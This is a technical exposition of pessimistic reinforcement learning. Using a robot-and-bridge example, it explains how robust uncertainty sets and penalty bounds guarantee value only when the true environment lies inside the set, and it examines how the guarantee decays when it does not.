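# Pessimistic reinforcement learning when the true environment lies outside the uncertainty set

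## What does a pessimistic learner promise, and on what condition?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Its best-known successes came from games and simulators, where a program can make millions of mistakes without harming anyone. That isn't possible in medicine or driving, where a learner often has only records of what other people did. It has to infer from those records what its own choices would lead to, and it can get this wrong.

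A pessimistic reinforcement learner keeps a set of environments that fit the available information, computes how each way of behaving would fare in the worst of them, and adopts the behavior whose worst case is best. It is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as the worst case it computed, provided that the real environment belongs to the set.

### Environments, policies and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, a starting distribution over states, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. We call $P$ the environment; the literature also calls it the transition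 model or the transition kernel. The learner does not know $P$, but we treat the rewards as known.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The long road always gets it home, for a reward of 0.6. A shortcut over an old bridge gets it home sooner, for a reward of 1, but if the bridge collapses the reward is −10. The only unknown is the probability $p$ that the bridge collapses when the robot crosses it, so each environment is a value of $p$.

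A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state, and a more elaborate policy may also take the past into account. The discounted value of a policy in an environment is

$$V(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\,\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that the learner collects at step $t$ when it follows $\pi$ in environment $P$. In words: add up all the rewards to come, shrink each by a factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) for every step of delay, and average over everything that chance might do. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The robot collects its only reward at once, so discounting does not touch it. The long road has value 0.6 in every environment, and the shortcut has value $(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-10)=1-11p$. The two are level at $p\approx 0.036$.

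The pessimist's "worst case" is the worst environment in the set, but value is still an average over good and bad luck within that environment. A pessimistic robot may therefore knowingly accept some chance of a collapse.

### How far apart two environments are

A learner usually builds its set by taking every environment within some distance, the radius, of a best estimate, the nominal model. Two distances come up constantly. Both compare two distributions $q$ and $p$ over next states. (In these two formulas $p$ is a whole distribution; for the robot, the single number $p$ determines it.) Total variation distance is

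$$d_{TV}(q,p)=\max_{E}\,|q(E)-p(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p(s')|,$$

the largest disagreement between the two about the probability of any event $E$. For the bridge it is simply the difference between the two collapse probabilities. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ measures how much more likely an outcome is under $q$ than under $p$, on a log scale, averaged over outcomes drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, it can change if $q$ and $p$ swap places, and it is infinite when an outcome is possible under $q$ but impossible under $p$.

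*Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a total variation set can include next states that the nominal model never produces, whereas a KL set cannot. Suppose the records of the bridge contain no collapse, so the nominal model gives collapse a probability of $p=0$. A KL set of any finite radius then contains only the environment where the bridge never falls, while a total variation set of radius 0.02 contains every $p$ up to 0.02.

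### Three forms of pessimism

Now suppose the robot has records of 100 earlier crossings, and the bridge collapsed in one of them. The best estimate is $p=0.01$, which makes the shortcut worth 0.89. The textbook normal approximation gives a 95% upper limit of $0.01+1.96\sqrt{0.01\times0.99/100}$, or about 0.03.

$P^*$ denotes the true environment and $\hat P$ the nominal model. Every pessimistic method gives each policy a cautious score $L(\pi)$ and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score. The methods differ in how they arrive at $L$.

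In a robust Markov decision process the learner starts from an explicit uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and

$$L(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V(\pi,P),\qquad\text{so the learner solves}\qquad \max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V(\pi,P).$$

Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the learner commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, responds with the most damaging environment in $\mathcal U$. The set may come from confidence intervals around observed frequencies, or a designer may choose it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats its shape and size as things to specify. A common further assumption, rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state, or for each state and action, so the minimum can be computed one step at a time. For the robot, a total variation set of radius 0.02 around $p=0.01$ contains every $p$ from 0 to 0.03.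 The worst is 0.03, which gives the shortcut a score of $1-0.33=0.67$.

Offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and no chance to try anything out, often uses a lower confidence bound instead:

$$L(\pi)=\hat V(\pi)-\Gamma(\pi),$$

an estimate of the policy's value minus a penalty for uncertainty. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the penalty step by step. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision. For each state and action it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$, cuts the result off at zero if it is negative, and chooses the action with the highest figure left. The penalty has to be a valid error bar: with probability at least $1-\xi$, for some small $\xi$, it must cover the estimation error for every state, action and step at once.

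The learner subtracts a penalty to counter a selection effect, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. Suppose many actions are all worth 0, and one of them appears in the data only once. That action can look excellent by luck, and a learner that ranks actions by their raw averages may well choose it just because it had so few trials. The penalty removes this advantage because it is large where the data are thin. For the robot, the estimate is 0.89, the penalty is $11\times0.02=0.22$, and the score is again 0.67.

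The two scores agree because subtracting a penalty gives the same answer as minimising over a set whenever the penalty equals the gap between the estimate and the worst case. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe an offline method that takes the minimum explicitly. Its set contains value functions, which assign an expected return to each state and action, instead of environments. The learner keeps the functions that are nearly consistent with the data and scores the policy by the lowest return among them.

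The Bayesian form begins with a list of hypotheses. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the learner holds a countable class $\mathcal M$ of possible environments, which need not be Markov, and gives each a prior probability. It updates these by Bayes' rule as observations come in, ranks the environments by posterior probability, and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Calling the resulting set $\mathcal M^\beta$,

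$$L(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal M^\beta}V(\pi,P).$$

With $\beta=0.95$ the learner looks for the worst case among hypotheses that together hold 95% of its belief. (Their agent can also hand decisions to a trusted mentor, and their theorems concern agent and mentor together.) Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses, $p=0.01$, $p=0.03$ and $p=0.10$. After one collapse in 100 crossings, their probabilities are about 0.715, 0.284 and 0.0006. The first two together pass the 95% threshold, so the third drops out and the shortcut again scores 0.67.

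### The guarantee in one line

For every policy $\pi$,

$$\text{if } P^*\in\mathcal U,\ \text{ then }\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}V(\pi,P)\;\le\;V(\pi,P^*).$$

$L(\pi)$ is a lower bound on the true value of $\pi$ because $P^*$ is in the uncertainty set, and the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any of its members. So the true value of the policy the learner picks is at least its score.

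Picking the policy with the highest floor also limits how far the learner can fall short of any other policy $\pi_0$. Since $V(\hat\pi,P^*)\ge L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi_0)$, the shortfall is at most $V(\pi_0,P^*)-L(\pi_0)$. Jiang and Xie derive this bound for a choice among uncertain options and draw the general lesson that the learner can do worse than a policy only if it underestimates that policy. It can't underestimate the long road, whose value is 0.6 in every environment. A pessimistic robot whose set contains the true environment therefore never does worse on average than the long road, and this is the sense in which people call such a learner safe.

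Each form of pessimism needs its own version of the condition. Papers on robust methods tend to state it in the set-up. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the true kernel lies in the uncertainty set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a known limit on the deviation between the true and estimated kernels, then concludes that the robust value is a lower bound on the true one. Jin and colleagues need a penalty that covers the error, and to construct one they assume that the data came from the same MDP in which the policy will run. They call such a dataset compliant and describe the assumption as minimal. Jiang and Xie need the policy's true value function to be among the candidates.

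The Bayesian learner's guarantee requires the true environment to be in $\mathcal M$, which Cohen and Hutter assume, and to rank high enough to be in $\mathcal M^\beta$. A posterior probability of at least $1-\beta$ is sufficient, because the hypotheses left out of $\mathcal M^\beta$ always have a total posterior probability below $1-\beta$.

An uncertainty set built from random data may contain the true kernel on some draws and miss it on others. Grand-Clément states as an exercise that the chosen policy is at least as likely to achieve its promised worst case as the set is to contain the true kernel. If the set contains the true kernel 95% of the time, the promise holds at least 95% of the time. It can hold more often, since the policy may also do well in an environment outside the set.

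In the proof, the amount of data, the choice of distance, the radius and the care taken in optimising matter only insofar as they help to put $P^*$ inside $\mathcal U$. If $P^*$ is outside, the proof gives no guarantee, not even a weaker one. Weaker bounds can be proved, but only with further assumptions. Making the set very large does not solve the problem. A set with every $p$ from 0 to 1 is certain to contain the truth, but the shortcut's worst case in it is −10, so the robot would refuse the bridge however sound it was.

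The maximisation can even favour a bad policy, because a policy can score highly either by being good or because the set leaves out the environments in which it is bad. The scores alone do not distinguish these cases. The penalty was meant to remove a similar selection effect, but a penalty designed for sampling error does not remove this one.

### The robot takes the shortcut

The long road scores 0.6 and the shortcut 0.67, so the pessimistic learner takes the shortcut across the bridge. Whether that is a good choice depends on the true probability that the bridge collapses.

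| True $p$ | Value of the shortcut | Gain or loss against the long road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the estimate) | 0.89 | +0.29 |
| 0.03 (edge of the set) | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| 0.036 (break-even) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.70 |

The promise holds everywhere inside the set. At $p=0.10$, which is outside it, the robot averages −0.10 even though it applied the method correctly. That is 0.77 below the minimum it was promised and 0.70 below the certain return from the long road.

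The example's result depends partly on the normal approximation, which is poor when the data contain a single collapse. An exact binomial calculation puts the 95% limit at about 0.05, which lowers the shortcut's worst-case return to 0.45, so the pessimist takes the long road. But a set that stops at 0.05 still excludes 0.10, and the robot avoids the bridge only because the long road returns more than 0.45. If the long road returned 0.4, the robot would cross the bridge and lose as before. The example keeps the limit of 0.03 in what follows, since the point does not depend on it.

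Bad luck is a poor explanation for such a reassuring record on a bridge with $p=0.10$, because 100 crossings at that rate would show one collapse or none only about 3 times in 10,000. It is far more likely that the recorded crossings differed from the one the robot is about to make. Perhaps the vehicles were lighter, or the weather was always dry. The dataset would then not be compliant in Jin and colleagues' sense, and a confidence limit computed from it, exact or approximate, would apply to the collapse probability of some other crossing.

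## How does the true environment end up outside the set?

A learner that builds its uncertainty set from data has to choose a radius, a distance to measure it in, and a list of states to divide the probability among. In the bridge example the radius was too small, so the set only included values of $p$ up to 0.03, while the true value was 0.10. The other two choices can also exclude the true environment, and a larger radius does not always make the set include it.

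### What a confidence level covers

The usual way to pick a radius is to ask that the set contain the true transition probabilities with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$ such as 0.05. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe a standard version based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average strays from the true one. If the data contain $n$ visits to a state and action, the set holds every distribution $p$ over next states with

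$$\lVert p-\bar p\rVert_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the observed frequencies, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The left side is the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. The factor $SA$ lets the statement hold for all states and actions at once.

The robot has one uncertain action with two outcomes, so $SA\,2^S$ equals 4. With 100 crossings and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.296, or 0.148 in total variation. The set then extends to $p=0.158$, the shortcut scores −0.74, and the robot takes the long road. The set contains the true value, $p=0.10$, only because the inequality is loose.

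The confidence level has nothing to do with that success. Petrik and Russell assume, much as Jin and colleagues do, that each recorded next state follows the true transition probabilities, so the 95% accounts only for sampling error. If all the crossings took place in dry weather, or someone altered the file, the set has a 95% chance of containing the distribution that produced the records, which may differ from the true one.

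More data then makes the robot's choice worse. Suppose the collapse rate is 0.01 in the dry and 0.10 in the wet, the robot will cross in the wet, and the recorded frequency stays at 0.01 as dry-weather records accumulate. With $n$ records the Hoeffding set ends at about $0.01+1.48/\sqrt n$, so it excludes the true rate of 0.10 once $n$ passes about 270. Beyond about 3,150 records the shortcut's worst-case score passes 0.6 and the robot starts to use the bridge. At 4,000 records the set ends at 0.033, which gives the shortcut a worst-case score of 0.63, while its true average is −0.10. With only 100 records, the robot stayed on the long road.

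Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves a general bound with the same structure on the loss from running a robust policy in an environment whose randomness follows a different distribution from the one that produced the samples. The statistical part of the bound typically vanishes as the sample grows. The other part measures the mismatch between the two distributions, and more samples from the wrong source do not reduce it.

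When sampling error is the only source of error, Ramani gives conditions on the radius under which the robust value is, with high probability, a valid bound on what the chosen policy will achieve. A learner that plugs in the observed frequencies and uses no radius lacks this guarantee. Ramani constructs a case where, if the required confidence is set high enough, the value this learner predicts is not a valid bound with that confidence at any sample size.

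### Tighter sets have less to spare

Hoeffding sets are often too wide to be useful, and much research tries to shrink them. A Bayesian learner can update a prior over transition probabilities on the data, then take the smallest ball around the posterior mean that leaves out less than $\delta$ of the posterior probability (with $\delta$ divided among the states and actions). Petrik and Russell call this a Bayesian credible region. At the 95% level, the learner believes, given this dataset, that the region contains the true environment with probability at least 95%, whereas a Hoeffding set would contain a fixed true environment in at least 95% of repeated datasets.

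For the bridge, a prior that treats every $p$ as equally likely gives a set that ends at about 0.046. If the designer adds data from 1,000 safe crossings of similar bridges elsewhere, the set ends at about 0.004 and the shortcut scores 0.95. This reasoning is correct if the other bridges really are similar, but otherwise the prior adds a second mismatch to the first.

Petrik and Russell's own method, RSVF, gives up the requirement that the set contain the truth at all. Their argument is that a confidence region protects every policy and every value function at once, while the learner will run only one policy. Let $v$ list the values of the possible next states under that policy, and let $p^*$ be the true distribution over them. The lower bound needs only

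$$\min_{p\in\mathcal U}\,p\cdot v\;\le\;p^*\cdot v,$$

so it is enough for the set to include some distribution at least as bad, by the measure of $v$, as the true one. RSVF uses samples from the posterior to find a threshold that $p^*\cdot v$ very probably exceeds, and makes sure that the set reaches down to it. Since $v$ depends on the set and the set on $v$, the algorithm alternates between them until they agree.

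Such a set can give a valid bound even if its only member is a wrong distribution. Suppose a crossing can end at home (value 1), in a delay (value 0) or in a collapse (value −10), with true probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The true average is 0.70. A set containing only the distribution (0.97, 0, 0.03) gives 0.67, which is a valid lower bound. If the delay's value is instead −5, perhaps because the robot acts differently afterwards, the true average falls to 0.30 but the set still gives 0.67. RSVF would rebuild the set for the new values, so this is not an error in the method. But anyone who reuses the set for another policy, or has the wrong values for the next states, loses the guarantee that the bound is valid.

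Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, keep the confidence requirement but change the shape of the set. They weight each next state in the distance measure, using an estimate of the value function to choose the weights. For the L1 norm (the sum of absolute differences), the best weight for a state is proportional to how far its value lies from a central reference value. Shifting probability towards a very bad or very good state then uses more of the radius than shifting it between middling ones, so the set is narrower in the directions that affect the return most. On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, weighting raised the return guaranteed at 95% confidence from 2,278 to 21,591 for a Bayesian set, but only from 490 to 655 for the corresponding Hoeffding set.

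These large gains come from removing slack, but slack also happened to cover the wet bridge in the Hoeffding calculation above. Russel and colleagues attribute the errors in the transition probabilities to small samples, and they simulated their datasets from the model they took to be true, so their experiment had no mismatch that could have shown the drawback of removing slack.

A designer may also skip the confidence calculation and tune the radius, keeping whichever value gives the best average return on held-out data. For the robot, held-out crossings from the same records would show the shortcut earning about 0.89 and the long road 0.6. The robot takes the bridge only if the total variation radius is below about 0.026, so tuning selects a radius below that value. A radius chosen this way has no associated $\delta$, and the minimum return over the tuned set may lie above or below the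 true return even when the data are representative.

### Making room for mismatch

If more data can't cover a change of environment, the designer has to add something that doesn't shrink with data. Wang, Sun and Zou, in *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, do this with a single set. Around the observed frequencies for each state and action they take a ball of radius

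$$R+\kappa(s,a),$$

where $R$ allows for the difference between the environment that produced the data and the one where the policy will run, and $\kappa$ allows for sampling error and falls as the pair $(s,a)$ gains observations. Earlier methods kept the two apart. Some subtracted a penalty for thin data from the value under a robust set, and others nested one uncertainty set inside another, which is harder to compute.

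For total variation, this works because of the triangle inequality. With high probability, the observed frequencies lie within $\kappa$ of the environment that produced the data, so anything within $R$ of that environment lies within $R+\kappa$ of the frequencies. The constructed set therefore contains the whole intended set, and its worst case is a valid lower bound.

KL and $\chi^2$ divergence do not obey the triangle inequality, so the argument fails for them. Wang, Sun and Zou instead choose $\kappa$ so that the errors in value roughly cancel. They prove that the learned policy comes close to the best robust policy for the intended set, but the computed value need not be a lower bound. They apply the same idea to total variation and get a smaller $\kappa$, again without guaranteed containment. "Robust with high probability" can therefore refer to either containment or a near-optimal policy,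 and only containment gives the guarantee derived in the previous section.

Neither result determines how large $R$ should be. Wang, Sun and Zou leave that choice to domain experts and treat it as fixed in advance. With the robot's sampling allowance of 0.02, an $R$ of 0.007 is enough to keep it off the bridge, but the set contains the true value of 0.10 only if $R$ is at least 0.07. Choosing an $R$ that large requires knowing that wet bridges are about ten times as dangerous as dry ones, which can't be learned from the dry-weather records.

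### An outcome that never happened

Now suppose the robot has 100 recorded crossings and no collapse. A bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing on each crossing would produce such a record 37% of the time, even without any mismatch.

A KL ball around a clean record contains only the model in which the bridge never falls. If the record contains one collapse, so that $\hat p=0.01$, a radius of 0.145 is enough to include $p=0.10$. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the radius reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, the worst case puts all its weight on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. For the bridge, that radius is about 4.6, at which the worst case is certain collapse and the shortcut scores −10. If the one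 collapse were missing from the record, the shortcut would score 1 at the same radius.

All but one of the other constructions change much less. The table gives the largest collapse probability in each set, and the shortcut's score when the record is clean.

| Set built from 100 crossings | One collapse | No collapse | Score with no collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
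| Total variation ball, radius 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Normal approximation, 95% | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact binomial interval, 95% | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.60 |
| Hoeffding set, 95% | 0.158 | 0.148 | −0.63 |

The normal approximation fails in the same way as the KL ball, since its width is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, which is zero when the data contain no failures. Exact binomial intervals, which *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses to build sets one transition at a time, still have positive width in that case. In this example, they give the shortcut and the long road almost the same worst-case value.

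Another fix is to move the center of the ball. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean after 100 crossings without a collapse is 1/102, so a large enough KL ball around it contains any $p$ below 1. Enough representative data also helps. The KL guarantee of Wang, Sun and Zou requires a dataset large enough that the expected count of the rarest transition is about $8\ln(1/\delta)$, or 24 for $\delta=0.05$. For a collapse probability of 1 in 100, that means about 2,400 crossings.

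Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that much earlier theory defined total variation as an $f$-divergence, like KL and $\chi^2$. That definition requires every environment in the set to give zero probability to whatever the nominal model rules out. So a total variation set of radius 0.02 may or may not contain a collapse that nobody has seen, depending on which definition a paper uses. Lu and colleagues show that the main computational formula still holds without the restriction.

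A Wasserstein ball can also include unseen outcomes, because the Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. The probability that the ball allows for them depends on the distances the designer assigns between states. If "home" and "collapse" are 1 apart, a ball of radius 0.02 around a clean record contains every $p$ up to 0.02. If they are 0.1 apart, it contains every $p$ up to 0.2.

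Some designers exclude unseen outcomes on purpose. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) notes that when the uncertainty set is a ball defined by a norm, the adversary can always reach any chosen group of states in one step with positive probability. No policy can then avoid disaster with certainty, so a common variant doesn't let the adversary add next states. This is sensible when physics rules those transitions out, but their absence from a dataset is much weaker evidence that they can't happen.

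### States that training never reaches

If the set includes an unseen state, the learner has to know what to do there, and Lu and colleagues prove that it sometimes can't find out. In their example, a good state gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state gives none. In training, an agent that starts in the good state stays there forever. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$. Two versions of the problem differ only in which action is better.

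The uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, so the worst case moves the agent into the bad state with probability $\rho$. A robust policy needs the right action there, but a learner that practices only in the training environment never visits the bad state and has to guess. In the three-step version, a wrong guess lowers the worst-case value by about $\rho(p-q)$ in every episode. Lu and colleagues show that for any algorithm, in at least one of the two versions, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps grows at least in proportion to $\rho HK$. The average shortfall per episode therefore never goes to zero, however long the learner practices. States that training reaches only very rarely cause a similar problem.

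The problem is hard because of the restriction on where data come from. A learner that can query a simulator at any state, or that has offline data covering the bad state, easily solves the same example. The problem also becomes tractable if the optimal robust policy's lowest value in any state is zero, because acting well in the worst state then gains nothing. The robot's case is similar, because the robot has no decision left to make once the bridge has collapsed.

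Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, present algorithms for KL and $\chi^2$ sets that learn nearly as fast as possible from the training environment alone, without any such assumption. This is possible largely because these sets leave out every transition that has zero probability in training. For KL, both their upper and lower bounds on the number of samples grow as $1/P_{\min}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability along the optimal robust policy's path. Rarer outcomes therefore take more samples to learn about, but an outcome with zero probability is left out of the problem entirely. If that outcome occurs in deployment, the learner has efficiently found the best policy for a set that excludes the true environment.

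### An outcome with no state

All of these distances compare distributions over the same list of next states. When there are no data, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* takes the most cautious option and admits every distribution over the list. But even that set contains no distribution that gives probability to a next state missing from the list.

Suppose that one crossing in 100 drops debris on a boat below, at a cost of −50, and that the robot's model knows only "home" and "collapse". With a 0.01 chance of collapse, the shortcut is really worth $0.98-0.10-0.50=0.38$. The robot's set promises at least 0.67, and its figure for the collapse is exactly right. (A robot that knows every outcome but can't see whether the bridge is wet has a different problem, a missing state feature.)

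Models with continuous states can represent more environments, but still not all of them. In Ramani's framework the next state is $F(x,a,w)$, a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance $w$, and the uncertainty set ranges over distributions of $w$. If $F$ is wrong, there may be no distribution of $w$ that reproduces the real system, however large the set's radius.

A designer can add a state for "anything else" and give it a low value. A KL ball around the raw frequencies gives this state zero probability until someone records a visit to it. A total variation ball of radius 0.02 allows it a probability of up to 0.02. If the state's value is −50, the shortcut's score drops from 0.67 to −0.13 and the robot takes the long road. If its value is −10, the same as a collapse, the score stays at 0.67 and the robot crosses.

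## How fast does the guarantee decay as the truth moves away from the set?

The worst-case guarantee no longer holds if $P^*$ is even slightly outside $\mathcal U$. A weaker guarantee that degrades with distance requires assuming that some environment in the set is close to the true one. The strength of this weaker guarantee depends mostly on how many steps the policy runs for.

### The simulation lemma

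Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action, so the value of any policy lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. Let $Q$ be the member of $\mathcal U$ nearest to the truth $P^*$, and let $d$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between their next-state distributions.

Now run the same policy $\pi$ in both environments, starting from the same state $s$. The immediate reward is the same, so only what follows can differ. Adding and subtracting $P^*\cdot V_Q$ gives

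$$V_{P^*}(s)-V_Q(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[(P^*-Q)\cdot V_Q\;+\;P^*\cdot(V_{P^*}-V_Q)\Big],$$

where $P^*$ and $Q$ stand for the next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$, and the dots are sums over next states.

The term $(P^*-Q)\cdot V_Q$ is the cost of landing in the wrong next state. Two distributions at distance $d$ can disagree about the average of a quantity by at most $d$ times its range, so this term is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. The term $P^*\cdot(V_{P^*}-V_Q)$ is the same gap one step later, averaged over next states. If $G$ is the largest gap from any starting state, then

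$$G\le\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}+\gamma G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G\le\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. Since $Q$ is in the set, its value is at least the worst-case score, and therefore

$$V(\pi,P^*)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

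When $d=0$, this is the original guarantee. If rewards also depend on the next state, the $\gamma$ in the numerator disappears. Because the learner's policy has the highest score, its true value is also at least $L(\pi_0)-\gamma d/(1-\gamma)^2$ for every alternative policy $\pi_0$.

The robot takes a single step and its rewards span 11 units, so the same argument limits its loss to $11d$. The largest $p$ in its uncertainty set is 0.03 and the wet bridge has $p=0.10$, so $d=0.07$ and the loss is at most 0.77. The robot fell below its guaranteed minimum by exactly this amount.

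### A 1% error at every step

The bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice because an error at one step can reduce the reward at every later step, and the error can happen again at each of those steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.01$, the bound subtracts 99 from a value that can be at most 100, so even a policy with a worst-case value of 100 would have a guarantee of 1.

Lobel and Parr show that the real loss can't be that large. The recursive proof in effect lets the two environments misplace a fresh 1% of probability at every step, and after 100 steps that adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. At least a fraction $1-d$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-d)^t$ is left after $t$ steps, and only the part that no longer overlaps can earn less. This gives a maximum loss of

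$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

A two-state example reaches this bound, so no better one is possible from the same information. In one environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a probability $d$ at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.01$, the value drops from 100 to about 50.3. The table gives the largest possible loss for the same $\gamma$, out of a maximum value of 100.

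| Per-step error $d$ | Loss allowed by the simulation lemma | Largest loss that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The two columns agree when $d$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$, which is also the only region where much of the guarantee remains. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss from an error of 0.01 is at most about 0.83 out of 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the loss from the same error can be half the maximum. A set that only just misses the truth may therefore be good enough for a short task and nearly worthless for a long one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result and suggests that improvements have to come from changing what the learner optimises, not from a sharper analysis of the same gap.

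### Errors in places the policy never visits

The lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, including ones the policy never reaches. Unrolling the recursion, instead of bounding it at each step, gives an exact expression for the gap:

$$V(\pi,P^*)-V(\pi,Q)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E_{P^*,\pi}\Big[(P^*-Q)(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\cdot V_Q\Big].$$

The expectation is over states and actions that $\pi$ actually produces in the true environment. An error anywhere else contributes nothing.

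This is why the set $[0,0.05]$ does the robot no harm, although it excludes the wet bridge. With that set the robot takes the long road, so it gets exactly the guaranteed 0.6 however wrong its model of the bridge is. But if the bridge is dry, with $p=0.01$, the robot gets 0.29 less than it would by crossing.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, prove bounds that show the same dependence. When a learner optimises its estimated model directly, their bound on its loss relative to the best policy is proportional to the largest model error anywhere. For their own method, the bound depends on the average error along the paths of the optimal policy and a trusted baseline policy. But they assume a valid error limit for every state and action, so the true environment is inside their uncertainty set.

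Their method picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline $\pi_B$:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\big[V(\pi,P)-V(\pi_B,P)\big].$$

Errors that affect both policies equally cancel in the subtraction, because both policies face the same environment. Suppose the gate at the robot's home sometimes jams, at an average cost of 0.2 on either route, and the model leaves this out. The long road is then worth 0.4, below the guaranteed 0.6, but the difference between the two routes stays the same, so the same route is still better. A guarantee relative to a baseline can therefore hold even when an omission breaks the absolute floor. An error about the wet bridge doesn't cancel, because only one of the routes crosses it. Optimizing the relative guarantee exactly is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues solve an approximation that treats the baseline's transitions as known.

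### When the data come from the wrong source

The simulation lemma takes the set as given. Ramani bounds the loss of a robust policy that a learner builds from $N$ samples of a disturbance distribution $\mu$ and then runs where the disturbance follows $\mu_{\text{true}}$. Ramani works with costs, so a higher value is worse. With at least the probability that a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the samples contains $\mu$, and from every starting state at once,

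$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{true}}^*\;\le\;\big(2\psi(\varepsilon)+\beta(\mu_{\text{true}},\mu)\big)\,\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how much more the learned policy costs than the best policy for the true environment. The distance $\beta$ is the most that the two distributions' averages of the same function can differ, when the function's size and steepness add up to at most 1. The function $\psi$ converts the radius $\varepsilon$ into that distance, and equals $2\varepsilon$ for total variation, $\varepsilon$ for Wasserstein and $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for KL. The constant $\Delta$ combines the size of the costs with the steepness of the costs and dynamics.

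The part with $\psi(\varepsilon)$ is the statistical error, and the part with $\beta(\mu_{\text{true}},\mu)$ is the mismatch, which Ramani calls the nonstatistical error.

The multiplier makes the bound hard to use on long tasks. $\Delta$ is at least the largest cost divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so with costs up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is at least a million. No policy can lose more than 100 in this problem, so the bound is informative only if the bracket is below 0.0001. The result also requires that the distance between nearby states grow by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$ per step, which is about 1.01 here.

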